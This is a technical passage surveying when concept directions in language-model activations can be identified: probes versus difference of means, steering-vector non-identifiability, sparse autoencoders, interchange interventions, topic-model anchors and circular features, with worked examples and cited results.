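A linear probe trained on the same labels generally gives a different vector from the difference of means, because its weights are chosen to best predict the label. If we fit the probe by least squares, its weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ − μ₀ is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance within each class. Suppose d₁ and d₂ are orthogonal with length one, and the unrelated variation has variance 0.04 in every direction. Politeness adds 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the variance along d₂ within each class. Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) is then 1/0.04 = 25 along d₁ and 0.6/0.20 = 3 along d₂, so the probe points along d₁ + 0.12d₂. If the unrelated variance is 1 instead,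 the probe points along d₁ + 0.52d₂, because formality is harder to read and politeness is more useful for predicting the label.

When the concept directions aren't orthogonal, the weights that read a concept differ from the vector that adds it, so even a probe unaffected by politeness can point in a different direction from d₁.

*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) compared how well both kinds of vector made a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model more truthful. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark rose from 25.7% to 28.8% with the difference of means, 27.0% with the probe's weights and 25.8% with a random direction. But the difference of means also changed the model's output distribution more (a KL divergence of 0.27, compared with 0.06 for the probe), so its higher accuracy doesn't show that it is closer to a direction for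 truth.

### Removing the blend

If we also have labels for politeness, we can compare formal with informal texts among the polite ones, then among the impolite ones. Each comparison gives d₁. This method removes only the effects of concepts we have labeled.

Paired texts can remove unlabelled concepts too. If someone rewrites each informal text to be formal and changes nothing else, every pair differs by d₁. Rajendran and colleagues argue that the pairs don't have to be this clean, because the other differences should cancel when we average over a diverse set. They cancel if they are as likely to go one way as the other. But if the formal version is usually more polite, the average still contains some of d₂, however many pairs we collect.

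A second dataset with a different correlation gives partial information. Suppose 60% of its formal texts and 30% of its informal ones are polite. Its difference of means is then d₁ + 0.3d₂, and subtracting that from the earlier difference leaves 0.3d₂, which has the direction of politeness. But if we don't know the percentages, we can't tell how much of d₂ to remove from either vector to get d₁.

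### Comparing whole datasets

Rajendran and colleagues prove that comparing whole distributions can reveal more than comparing averages. In their model, an unknown function maps an unobserved vector z to a text. The function may be nonlinear but must be injective and differentiable. A concept is a vector a, and its strength in the text is the inner product a·z. The researcher has a base dataset, in which z has density p(z), and several selected datasets. Each selected dataset over-represents texts in which certain concepts are close to chosen strengths, with Gaussian noise of variance σ² in the selection.

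Suppose one dataset selects for a formality of 1 and another for a formality of 0. Their densities are proportional to

p(z) exp(−(1 − a·z)²/2σ²) and p(z) exp(−(a·z)²/2σ²).

Taking the logarithm of their ratio cancels p(z) and the squared terms, leaving a·z/σ² plus a constant. This log-ratio depends only on formality, even if formal texts are usually polite, because that correlation is part of p(z), which cancels. The difference of means would still include politeness.

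This works only if the selection depends on formality alone. If the researcher finds formal texts by searching for "Dear Sir", the selection also favours polite texts directly, so politeness no longer cancels out.

For n concepts, the theorem requires linearly independent concept vectors and enough variety in the selections. In particular, for every pair of concepts, some dataset must select for one and not the other. The researcher doesn't need to know which concepts each dataset selects for. Typically n + 2 datasets, including the base dataset, are enough. For 5 concepts in a model with 1,000 latent dimensions, that means about 7 datasets, whereas recovering the entire latent vector would take about 1,000.

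The theorem identifies the strengths of these concepts up to order, scale and a constant shift, but not the rest of the latent vector. It therefore determines how to read each concept but not how to steer it. If formality is one of 5 concepts in a 1,000-dimensional space, a 995-dimensional set of displacements would raise it by one unit and leave the other four unchanged.

Rajendran and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data with two to four concepts in three to eight latent dimensions. They measured recovery by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the average absolute correlation between the learned concepts and the true concepts they are matched with. MCC ranged from 0.86 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

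### Learning from diverse classes

Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, don't require concepts to be linear or the selection noise to be Gaussian. Their data are observations with class labels, and each class affects some of the concepts. In their example, sharks are predators with sleek bodies, turtles have shells, and both live in the ocean. Comparing the two classes separates "predator" and "sleek body" from the other concepts, but not from each other.

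The theorem requires structural diversity to identify every concept that depends on the classes. For each concept, there must be a group of classes in which only one class affects that concept and the others together affect all the remaining concepts. The concepts must also be independent given the classes, and the fitted model must use no more links between classes and concepts than necessary. In the formality example, a single formal-or-informal label doesn't provide structural diversity because it changes the distributions of both formality and politeness. Structural diversity would require one class that affects formality but not politeness and another that affects politeness but not formality.

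Under these conditions and some technical requirements, each recovered concept is an invertible function of one true concept. Concepts that don't depend on the classes can be separated from the others only as a group. Because the function can be nonlinear, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. Zheng and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and five image datasets, not on language models. In the simulations, the method recovered concepts better when the data met the structural conditions.

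The classes can also come from the model's own behaviour. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates from a biography whether someone earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for accountants the answer depends on gender. The probability of "yes" therefore divides the biographies into four classes. Two of these, male and female accountants, differ only in gender.

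Their theorem shows that the concepts can be identified up to order and scale if the log-probability of each class is linear in the concepts, up to a constant shared by all classes, and every concept is the only necessary difference between some pair of classes. It covers only concepts that affect the chosen behaviour. On simulated data with two or three concepts, the method's MCC was between 0.89 and 0.99, compared with 0.60 to 0.86 for two methods without the one-concept constraint.

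### Pairs that differ in several unknown concepts

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of texts without labels. The texts in a pair may differ in several concepts, and nobody has to know which ones. For instance, the two texts might describe glasses that differ in colour and texture but not in shape. The autoencoder represents the difference between the two texts' activations as a sum of as few learned directions as possible. Concepts that are the same in both texts cancel, so the learned directions only have to cover those that change.

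If the autoencoder has exactly as many directions as there are changing concepts, and its sparsity limit equals the true average number of changes, the directions are identifiable up to order and scale under four assumptions:

- Activations are linear in the concepts.
- The directions of the changing concepts are linearly independent, so there can't be more of them than dimensions.
- The changes span the whole space of changing concepts.
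- For every changing concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed between them include changes in all the others. The sizes of the changes must also follow a continuous distribution.

The requirement that changes be continuous excludes yes-or-no concepts, and the formality example shows why this requirement matters. Suppose half of all texts are formal and we pair texts at random. The table counts the directions needed to describe the difference within each pair, first with the true directions and then with a dictionary that replaces d₂ with d₁ + d₂.

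| Difference between the texts | Share of pairs | With d₁ and d₂ | With d₁ and d₁ + d₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 0 | 0 |
| Formality only | 16% | 1 | 1 |
| Politeness only | 16% | 1 | 2 |
| One text is both more formal and more polite | 32% | 2 | 1 |
| One text is more formal, the other more polite | 2% | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | 1.00 | 0.84 |

The wrong dictionary is sparser, so training the autoencoder would favor it. If the sizes of the two changes varied independently, the blend would almost never match both. The wrong dictionary would then need 1.16 directions on average, and the true directions would be sparser.

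Joshi and colleagues tested the method on final-layer activations of Gemma-2-2B. The table gives MCC scores for their method, a public SAE and a linear probe trained on the concept labels.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Public SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two concepts, both may change | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Two correlated concepts, one changes at a time | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
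| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The new method's advantage was largest with correlated concepts, but each of those pairs changed only one concept, so the data already separated the two. On the four real datasets, the labelled probe beat the new method, which barely improved on the SAE for refusal. These experiments also went beyond what the theorem covers, because they learned as many directions as the activation has dimensions. When Joshi and colleagues increased the number of directions beyond the number of changing concepts, MCC dropped substantially but steering became more accurate, so better steering does not always indicate better identification.

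### Different steering vectors with the same effect

Researchers often use steering to justify a direction's label. For example, if adding the vector makes the output more formal, they infer that it represents formality. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) object in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that many other vectors could have the same effect.

Let J(x) be the matrix that converts a small change in the activation for text x into the resulting change in the next-token scores. Adding αv to the activation changes the scores by approximately αJ(x)v. If moving the activation along some nonzero vector v₀ doesn't change the scores, so that J(x)v₀ = 0, then adding v + v₀ has the same effect as adding v. The same is true for any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many steering vectors are equivalent.

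In models with LayerNorm, such as GPT-2, for example, every layer subtracts the mean of the coordinates from its input, and so does the final step that computes the scores. Adding the same number to every coordinate of the residual stream therefore never changes the output. Models with RMSNorm, such as Llama and Qwen, don't subtract the mean, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

Otherwise, we have to assume that an ignored vector exists. J(x) has one row per vocabulary token and one column per coordinate. With 50,000 tokens and a few thousand coordinates, it can have full column rank, in which case it maps no nonzero vector to zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that its effective rank is usually much lower. But J(x) depends on the text, and the same v₀ has to be ignored for every text. If J(x) maps only horizontal displacements to zero for one text and only vertical ones for another,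 no nonzero vector in the plane is ignored for both.

Their experiments used the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B and five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Each steering vector was the average difference over 50 pairs of prompts. They added random vectors orthogonal to the steering vector, then used classifiers to score the outputs for the trait. They measured the change in standard deviations of the scores and called anything below 0.2 negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average change was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen.

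Other tests gave larger changes. With 50 random vectors per trait, the average change exceeded 0.2 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama, with a maximum of 0.29. In a test on different kinds of prompts, the change reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers.

The paper also compares differences of means with the first principal component of the activations. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their trait scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. Similar scores are informative only if both vectors steer strongly, because two vectors that barely affect the trait also get similar scores.

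### What a behavioural score leaves out

A trait score reduces the output to one number. When a small vector v is added to the activation, the change in the score depends only on the inner product u·v, where u is the direction in which the score increases fastest. In a 4,096-dimensional stream, changes within the 4,095 dimensions orthogonal to u therefore have no first-order effect on the score. Five scores would still leave at least 4,091 dimensions undetectable in this way, even if the later layers use all of them.

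Venkatesh and Kurapath found that the later layers did respond to their added vectors. Adding an orthogonal vector of the same length as the steering vector moved the next-token scores 54% to 105% as far as the steering vector did.

They instead emphasise that this movement was smaller than the movement from replacing the steering vector with a random one of equal length. For Qwen, the ratio of the first movement to the second was between 0.67 and 0.73. But replacing a vector with an orthogonal one of equal length produces a displacement √2 times as long as adding the orthogonal vector does, so we should expect a ratio of about 1/√2, or 0.71, if the added vectors are not special. For Llama the ratio was lower, between 0.47 and 0.68, mainly because the steering vector moved the scores more than an orthogonal vector did.

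Their estimate of how much of the residual stream has no effect is also indirect. They counted the directions in which activations varied across 200 prompts, and that count can't exceed 199 however many directions affect the output. They acknowledge that they didn't check whether the directions with little variation are the ones later layers ignore.

At the last layer, the full next-token distribution determines the added steering vector if the diversity condition holds, even when different vectors give the same trait scores. Suppose adding v or v′ to the final activation gives the same next-token probabilities. Then the log-ratio equation behind linear identifiability implies that (v − v′)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = 0 for every token y. Under the diversity condition, these differences between unembedding vectors span the whole space, so v = v′.

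### Middle layers

In middle layers, whether these methods can single out a direction depends on how the directions that barely affect the output change from one text to another. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) measured how strongly the output responds to small displacements of the activations in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For a single context, the response was concentrated in about 1% of the dimensions, with a median effective number of directions between 23 and 47, depending on the model.

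The effective number of directions is the square of the sum of the sensitivities, divided by the sum of their squares. It can be small even if the model has some sensitivity to every direction. For example, if 24 directions have a sensitivity of 1 and another 4,000 have 0.001, the effective number is about 33.

The sensitive directions also change with the context. Shafran and Geva compared the directions that most increase a given concept's tokens in different contexts. These directions were nearly orthogonal in early layers, and in most models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 even in later layers. A vector with almost no effect on one text may therefore have a clear effect on another. To show that two middle-layer vectors are equivalent, we would have to compare full next-token distributions over many texts. Neither paper shows how many directions would remain undetectable in such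 a test.

Knowing how the output responds can still help choose between vectors that fit the labels. Shafran and Geva restricted linear probes to the 128 directions with the largest average effect on the output. Median steering scores improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while classification accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of an ordinary probe's weight vector therefore lies in directions that help predict the label but have little effect on the output.

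Even if a test determines exactly which vector someone added, it doesn't determine which vector represents formality, because "more formal" doesn't specify how the probability of every token should change. Adding d₁ and adding d₁ + 0.6d₂ both increase formality, and the test singles out d₁ only if we also require politeness to stay the same.

Another version of the paper, *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, states that independence, sparsity, several environments or consistency across layers can make steering vectors identifiable. Venkatesh and Kurapath did not test in their experiments whether imposing independence or sparsity has this effect.

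### Several explanations that pass the same causal tests

A stricter kind of test checks where the network stores the intermediate values of a proposed algorithm. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on one input, replaces part of its activation with the value from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a subspace that passes this test.

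More than one interpretation of a network can pass every interchange intervention. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms as explanations of a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute whether exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found that 159 mappings from the algorithms' intermediate values to neurons passed every intervention, including at least one for each algorithm. They also found 85 parts of the network that could do the task on their own, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

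As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decrease was no longer significant beyond four tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem of multiple explanations to disappear at scale has to demonstrate it.

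*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how an intervention can have the right effect through the wrong part of the network. For example, suppose an activation has three coordinates, (p, q, r), and the output is p + 2r. Texts with the concept have the activation (1, 1, 0), and texts without it have (0, 0, 0). The model therefore uses p to represent the concept. The coordinate q also varies with the concept but has no effect on the output, while r could affect the output but is always zero.

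If we take a text without the concept and replace its component along (0, 1, 1)/√2 with the component from a text that has it, the activation becomes (0, 0.5, 0.5) and the output becomes 1, as if the concept were present. But p hasn't changed. The intervention used the variation in q to change r, which Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway. They argue that we need further evidence before saying that the model represents the concept in the patched subspace, but they don't conclude that such interventions are useless.

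In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) respond that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. Méloux and colleagues say the reply also argues that an explanation found by distributed alignment search remains useful for predicting and controlling the model. They think the dispute can be resolved by stating what the explanation is for.

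In the three-coordinate example, the direction (0, 1, 1)/√2 is good enough for controlling the output, but it is not where the model stores the concept. Deleting this component from a text with the concept can't show that we have the wrong direction, because the activation becomes (1, 0.5, −0.5) and the output drops to 0, as it would if we deleted p. We can detect the mistake by copying both q and r in full. The activation then becomes (0, 1, 0) and the output stays at 0, even though the copied plane contains the direction that had seemed to carry the concept.

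## Which of these assumptions can a residual stream satisfy?

A language model's residual stream probably doesn't satisfy the assumptions of any of these guarantees exactly, so it matters whether a guarantee fails gradually or completely. For example, independent component analysis becomes only slightly less accurate when concepts are slightly correlated, but it fails completely when a concept's values lie evenly around a circle, because it can't distinguish one pair of axes in the circle's plane from another.

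### The intersection theorem

Squires and Ravikumar prove a theorem that puts several of the guarantees into one form. Suppose two models each consist of a distribution of concepts and a map from concepts to activations. If both models give the same distribution of activations, then under the theorem's conditions a one-to-one function τ, called a relabelling, converts one model's concept values into the other's. The relabelling might be a reordering, a rotation or a nonlinear distortion.

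The relabelled concepts must still satisfy the assumptions about concepts, and the new map must still satisfy the assumptions about how concepts produce activations. If the only relabellings that both sets of assumptions allow are reorderings and rescalings, the concepts are identifiable up to order and scale.

The proof is short when concepts determine activations exactly. Let g and g′ be the two models' maps from concepts c and c′ to activations. Since g(c) and g′(c′) have the same distribution, the function τ = g′⁻¹ ∘ g turns c into a variable with the distribution of c′. The theorem also allows noise if both models add it in the same way and adding it never makes two different noiseless distributions identical. Gaussian noise with a known covariance meets both conditions. The earlier example with features u and v fails the first, because the amount of noise between concept and feature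 differs between its two explanations. The theorem also requires every allowed distribution of concepts to cover the whole concept space.

Independent component analysis assumes that the map is linear and one-to-one, and that the concept strengths are independent with variance one. The first assumption allows the strengths to be transformed by any invertible matrix T, while the second allows many functions, including nonlinear ones. If both assumptions allow T, it turns strengths with covariance I into strengths with covariance TTᵀ, which must also be I. T must therefore be a rotation or reflection, and any of these is possible because they all leave a round Gaussian distribution unchanged.

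Excluding Gaussian concepts removes nearly all of these rotations. By Darmois's theorem, if two weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, every variable with a non-zero weight in both sums is Gaussian. A rotation that mixes concepts puts at least two of them into more than one sum, so the sums can be independent only if at least two concepts are Gaussian. A single Gaussian concept can therefore be allowed. Reorderings and sign reversals remain, since both preserve independence, variance and non-Gaussianity, although Squires and Ravikumar state that only reorderings do.

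For a sparse dictionary, the concept space consists of all codes with at most s active atoms. If the dictionary's spark is greater than 2s, a relabelling must be linear and keep all these codes sparse. Replacing c₂ with c₁ + c₂ would turn some codes with s active atoms into codes with s + 1, so a relabelling can only reorder and rescale the concepts. In a mixture model, the concept is one of K labels, and a one-to-one function can only permute them. For Gaussian mixtures, the difficult step is showing that different mixtures have different distributions, which Yakowitz and Spragins proved.

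### Does the theorem cover anchor words?

The same reasoning works for topic models, which Squires and Ravikumar don't discuss, when documents are long enough to estimate their word probabilities almost exactly. Suppose A and A′ are two topic matrices with anchor words, and A = A′T. The row of A′ for an anchor word of topic k has only one non-zero entry, so the same row of A is a positive multiple of row k of T. Since A has no negative entries, neither does T. Exchanging A and A′ shows that T⁻¹ has none either. If neither a matrix nor its inverse has negative entries, the matrix can only reorder and rescale the topics, and the scale is fixed because each topic's probabilities sum to one.

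This argument doesn't need the theorem's condition that concepts cover the whole space, and that condition can lead to a different answer. In the example with sport and law, suppose the share of sport in the first model takes every value from 0 to 1. Then in the second model, which fits the documents equally well, it ranges only from 0 to 13/15. We would choose the first model if we required full coverage, but the second if we required anchor words.

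With short documents, the theorem doesn't apply directly even if the topics are identifiable, because different distributions of topic proportions can give the same distribution of documents.

### The guarantees compared

The table summarises the guarantees. "Uniqueness only" means that the identifiability proof assumes the exact distribution of the data.

| Method | What is assumed | What is recovered | Remaining ambiguity | Finite-sample guarantee | What could be checked in activations |
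|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor words | A word unique to each topic; varied proportions | Topics and how often they occur together | Order | Yes | Whether labelled pure texts lie at the corners of a flat simplex |
| Anchor-free topics | Sufficiently scattered topics; varied proportions | Topics and how often they occur together | Order | Uniqueness only | Whether the fitted points fill enough of the simplex |
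| Three-view mixtures | Three views independent given the component, with enough rank | Components and weights | Order | Yes, if the means are linearly independent | Whether views are independent within a labelled component |
| Gaussian mixtures | Gaussian components | Means, covariances and weights | Order | Data needed can grow exponentially with the number of components | Whether labelled clusters are Gaussian |
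| Independent components | Linear map; independent strengths, at most one Gaussian | Directions and strengths | Order, scale and sign | Uniqueness only | Whether fitted strengths are independent and non-Gaussian |
| Sparse dictionaries | Exact sparse sums; large spark; varied combinations | Directions and codes | Order, scale and sign | Uniqueness only | Reconstruction error, overlap between atoms, and which atoms occur together |
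| Paired shifts | Linear activations; sparse, continuous and varied changes | Directions of the concepts that change | Order, scale and sign | Uniqueness only | Whether concepts change separately in labelled pairs |

Sometimes no model in the assumed class matches the data. Squires and Ravikumar describe this case as an open problem. It is probably the usual case for language models, so we have to work out the effect of violating each assumption separately.

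### Concepts that form circles

Methods that return one direction per concept assume that a concept's values lie along a line. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found exceptions by clustering the atoms of SAEs trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Some clusters reconstructed a circle on which the days of the week or the months appeared in calendar order. In intervention experiments, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day two days after Monday.

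Independent component analysis fails within the plane of such a circle. If every point on the circle is equally likely, the kurtosis is −1.5 in every direction, so no axis is the least Gaussian by this measure. Seven evenly spaced points give the same result. The two coordinates are also never independent, because each determines the other up to sign.

SAEs can reconstruct a circle well without having identifiable atoms. Engels and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty discourages using two atoms for every point, so a large dictionary instead spreads many atoms around the circle. With n evenly spaced atoms and one active at a time, the largest error is sin(π/n) times the radius, or 0.43 times the radius for 7 atoms and 0.06 times for 50. Rotating all the atoms by the same angle doesn't change the average or largest error on a uniform circle. But if the activations form seven clusters,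 one for each day, each cluster can have its own atom. Rotating the atoms then makes the fit worse, so they can be identifiable.

Engels and colleagues reported that the weekday circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, instead found seven discrete states. When they moved an early-layer activation in Llama-3.1-8B around the circle at constant speed, the output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. They also gave the model sentences that combined a day with one of 22 clock times. The time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, about as far as unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" did, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Steering along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted, while steering off the circle changed it by one or two hours.

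In ordinary web text, the activations also clustered around the seven days. But Gupta and colleagues measured them at the weekday's own token, which has only seven possible meanings, so concepts without a fixed set of names might behave differently. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the geometry of other curved representations reflects uncertainty between a concept's values. For weekdays, Gupta and colleagues found that uncertainty between two days did not fill the space between their clusters with activations.

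Seven clusters in a plane fit a Gaussian mixture model if each cluster is Gaussian, but they don't meet the rank condition for a three-view method that uses only their means. With seven components, the Kruskal ranks of the three views must sum to at least 16. Here they sum to at most 9, because the means in each view span at most three dimensions.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) show in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that concepts with separate directions can trace out a curve if their strengths are correlated, so a curve doesn't by itself rule out linear directions. In their experiments, small sets of SAE atoms reproduced curves for dates and colours.

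### Concepts that occur together

Independent component analysis always returns uncorrelated strengths, so it can't recover the true ones if they are correlated. In the earlier example, where 80% of formal texts and 20% of informal ones are polite, formality and politeness have a correlation of 0.6 if half of all texts are formal. If the two recovered strengths are equally accurate, each has a correlation of at most 0.95 with the true one. For concepts with a correlation of 0.2, the limit is 0.995. The error therefore grows gradually with the correlation between concepts, and more data doesn't remove it.

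Anchor methods work with correlated topics as long as the topic-pair matrix has full rank. It loses rank if, for example, two topics always occur in the same ratio. A Gaussian mixture can treat each combination of concepts as a separate component, so correlation between concepts changes only the components' weights. The paired-shift method cannot separate two concepts that always change together in a fixed ratio.

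Nested concepts, such as tennis and sport in the earlier example, are harder for sparse dictionaries. Chanin and co-authors studied a related problem called feature absorption, in which the atom for a general concept doesn't activate on some texts because a more specific atom already includes that concept.

Peng and colleagues found this pattern in SAEs trained on text embeddings from a Gemini model. In a dictionary of 2,048 atoms, the atom for text beginning with "a" was active on all examples beginning with "ah", but on only 24% of those beginning with "ab" and 34% of those beginning with "ap". In a dictionary of 131,072 atoms, one atom was active on at least 93% of examples in each of these groups.

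They explain what remains identifiable with an equation. Let a_p and a_c be the directions of the parent and child concepts, with strengths z_p and z_c. For any λ ≥ 0,

z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + λz_c)a_p + z_c(a_c − λa_p).

The child's direction can therefore change without affecting the fit, but both atoms remain active on exactly the same texts. Peng and colleagues prove that a large enough dictionary approximately recovers these on-off patterns for families of nested concepts that are common enough. In those cases, we can approximately identify the texts in which the child occurs, even though we cannot identify its direction at all.

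They assume that a child can be stronger than its parent. If the child is never stronger, λ can also be as low as −1 without making a strength negative. At λ = −1, the parent's new strength is zero whenever the two original strengths are equal, so the on-off pattern is no longer identifiable either.

### Too many concepts, or an unknown number

A linear map from 4,096 concept strengths to 768 coordinates can't be one-to-one when the strengths vary freely, so the guarantee for independent components doesn't apply. The anchor construction also fails if the number of corners exceeds the number of dimensions by more than one, because the corners can't form a simplex. For paired shifts, the limit applies only to the concepts that change. Gaussian mixtures have no such limit, and sparse dictionaries are designed for more concepts than dimensions.

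Squires and Ravikumar's main theorem compares models with the same concept space, and therefore the same number of concepts. In practice, we don't know that number, and choosing the wrong one harms both anchor methods and mixture models.

For sparse dictionaries, Peng and colleagues prove that we can partly avoid choosing the number of atoms in advance. Suppose the true dictionary has M atoms, uses at most K per activation, and satisfies one side of the isometry condition, and that every combination of K atoms occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. Then no other dictionary that satisfies the isometry condition can reconstruct every activation exactly with fewer than K active atoms. A dictionary with fewer than M atoms would need at least 2K active atoms for some activations. But the assumption that every combination occurs is as unrealistic here as in the classical theorem.

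Peng and colleagues also prove a recovery principle for a dictionary with m atoms, where m is less than M. It guarantees approximate recovery of every concept whose frequency is at least a constant times the combined frequency of all concepts outside the m most common. Rare concepts therefore lose the guarantee first. If frequency falls with the square of a concept's rank, the number of concepts guaranteed grows only as √m, so quadrupling the dictionary doubles it. The theorem also requires that every text has exactly K active concepts, that the sparsity is set to this K, and that each concept occurs without any given other concept at some minimum rate. In simulations, they found better recovery than the theorem guarantees.

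### Which assumptions can be tested after fitting?

Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking whether a trained SAE's dictionary has a spark greater than 2s. If it does, the fitted model is identifiable among models that satisfy this condition and the other assumptions about sparse codes. Computing the spark exactly is NP-hard, but they point out that it can be bounded from below using the similarity between atoms. The standard lower bound is 1 + 1/μ, where μ is the largest absolute cosine between two atoms.

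This bound is too weak for a typical SAE. With 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, μ must be at least 0.0325 however we arrange the atoms. At best, the bound shows that the spark is at least 32, which is enough for codes with 15 active atoms but not for the 40 that Nelson and colleagues used. Calculating the spark exactly wouldn't be very informative either, since almost any random dictionary has a large spark. Their isometry measure is more useful because it depends on which atoms have high scores on real activations.

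We can test independence by measuring the mutual information between fitted strengths. For two-dimensional features, Engels and colleagues measure it for every rotation of the axes and take the minimum. They also measure the share of points that lie in a narrow band, which should be large if the feature consists of two concepts that never occur together. A circle should have high mutual information at every rotation and relatively few points in any band.

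Data can sometimes show that not every topic has an anchor word, but cannot confirm that every topic does. In the earlier example with six words and three topics, anchor words for all three topics would make every word's position a weighted average of the three anchor words' positions. The six positions form a hexagon, so no three of them can play this role, and at least one topic has no anchor word. With two topics, this test can never rule out anchor words, as the example with the impure "judge" showed.

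Peng and colleagues instead test predictions of their theory. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 atoms on text embeddings from two models, one from the Gemini family and one based on Llama. They tested three predictions:

- Common concepts should remain as the dictionary grows. About 73% of the atoms in the 4,096-atom Gemini SAE had a match in every larger one, as did 69% for the other model. A match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
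- SAEs trained on different data should share atoms. Between 26% and 59% matched, compared with at most 15% of principal components.
- Large dictionaries should recover both general and specific concepts. For spelling, geography and biological species, average recovery at every level of the hierarchy was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 atoms.

With thousands of dimensions, these matches can't be due to chance. But the comparison with principal components is weak evidence, because components with similar variances can rotate a lot when the data change slightly. Matches could also reflect biases that the SAEs share, so an untrained model would be a useful control here too.

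The results also depend on the number of active atoms. In some SAEs, the atom for text beginning with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then recovered. The theory predicts this pattern, but it disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active atoms as the largest.

Peng and colleagues tested embeddings, which represent whole texts, and suggest testing residual streams next. In GPT-2's residual stream, Leask and colleagues found atoms in larger SAEs that combined several atoms from smaller ones. Both results could be correct if Leask and colleagues' larger SAEs were still too small or used too few active atoms. Training even larger SAEs on residual-stream activations would help test this.
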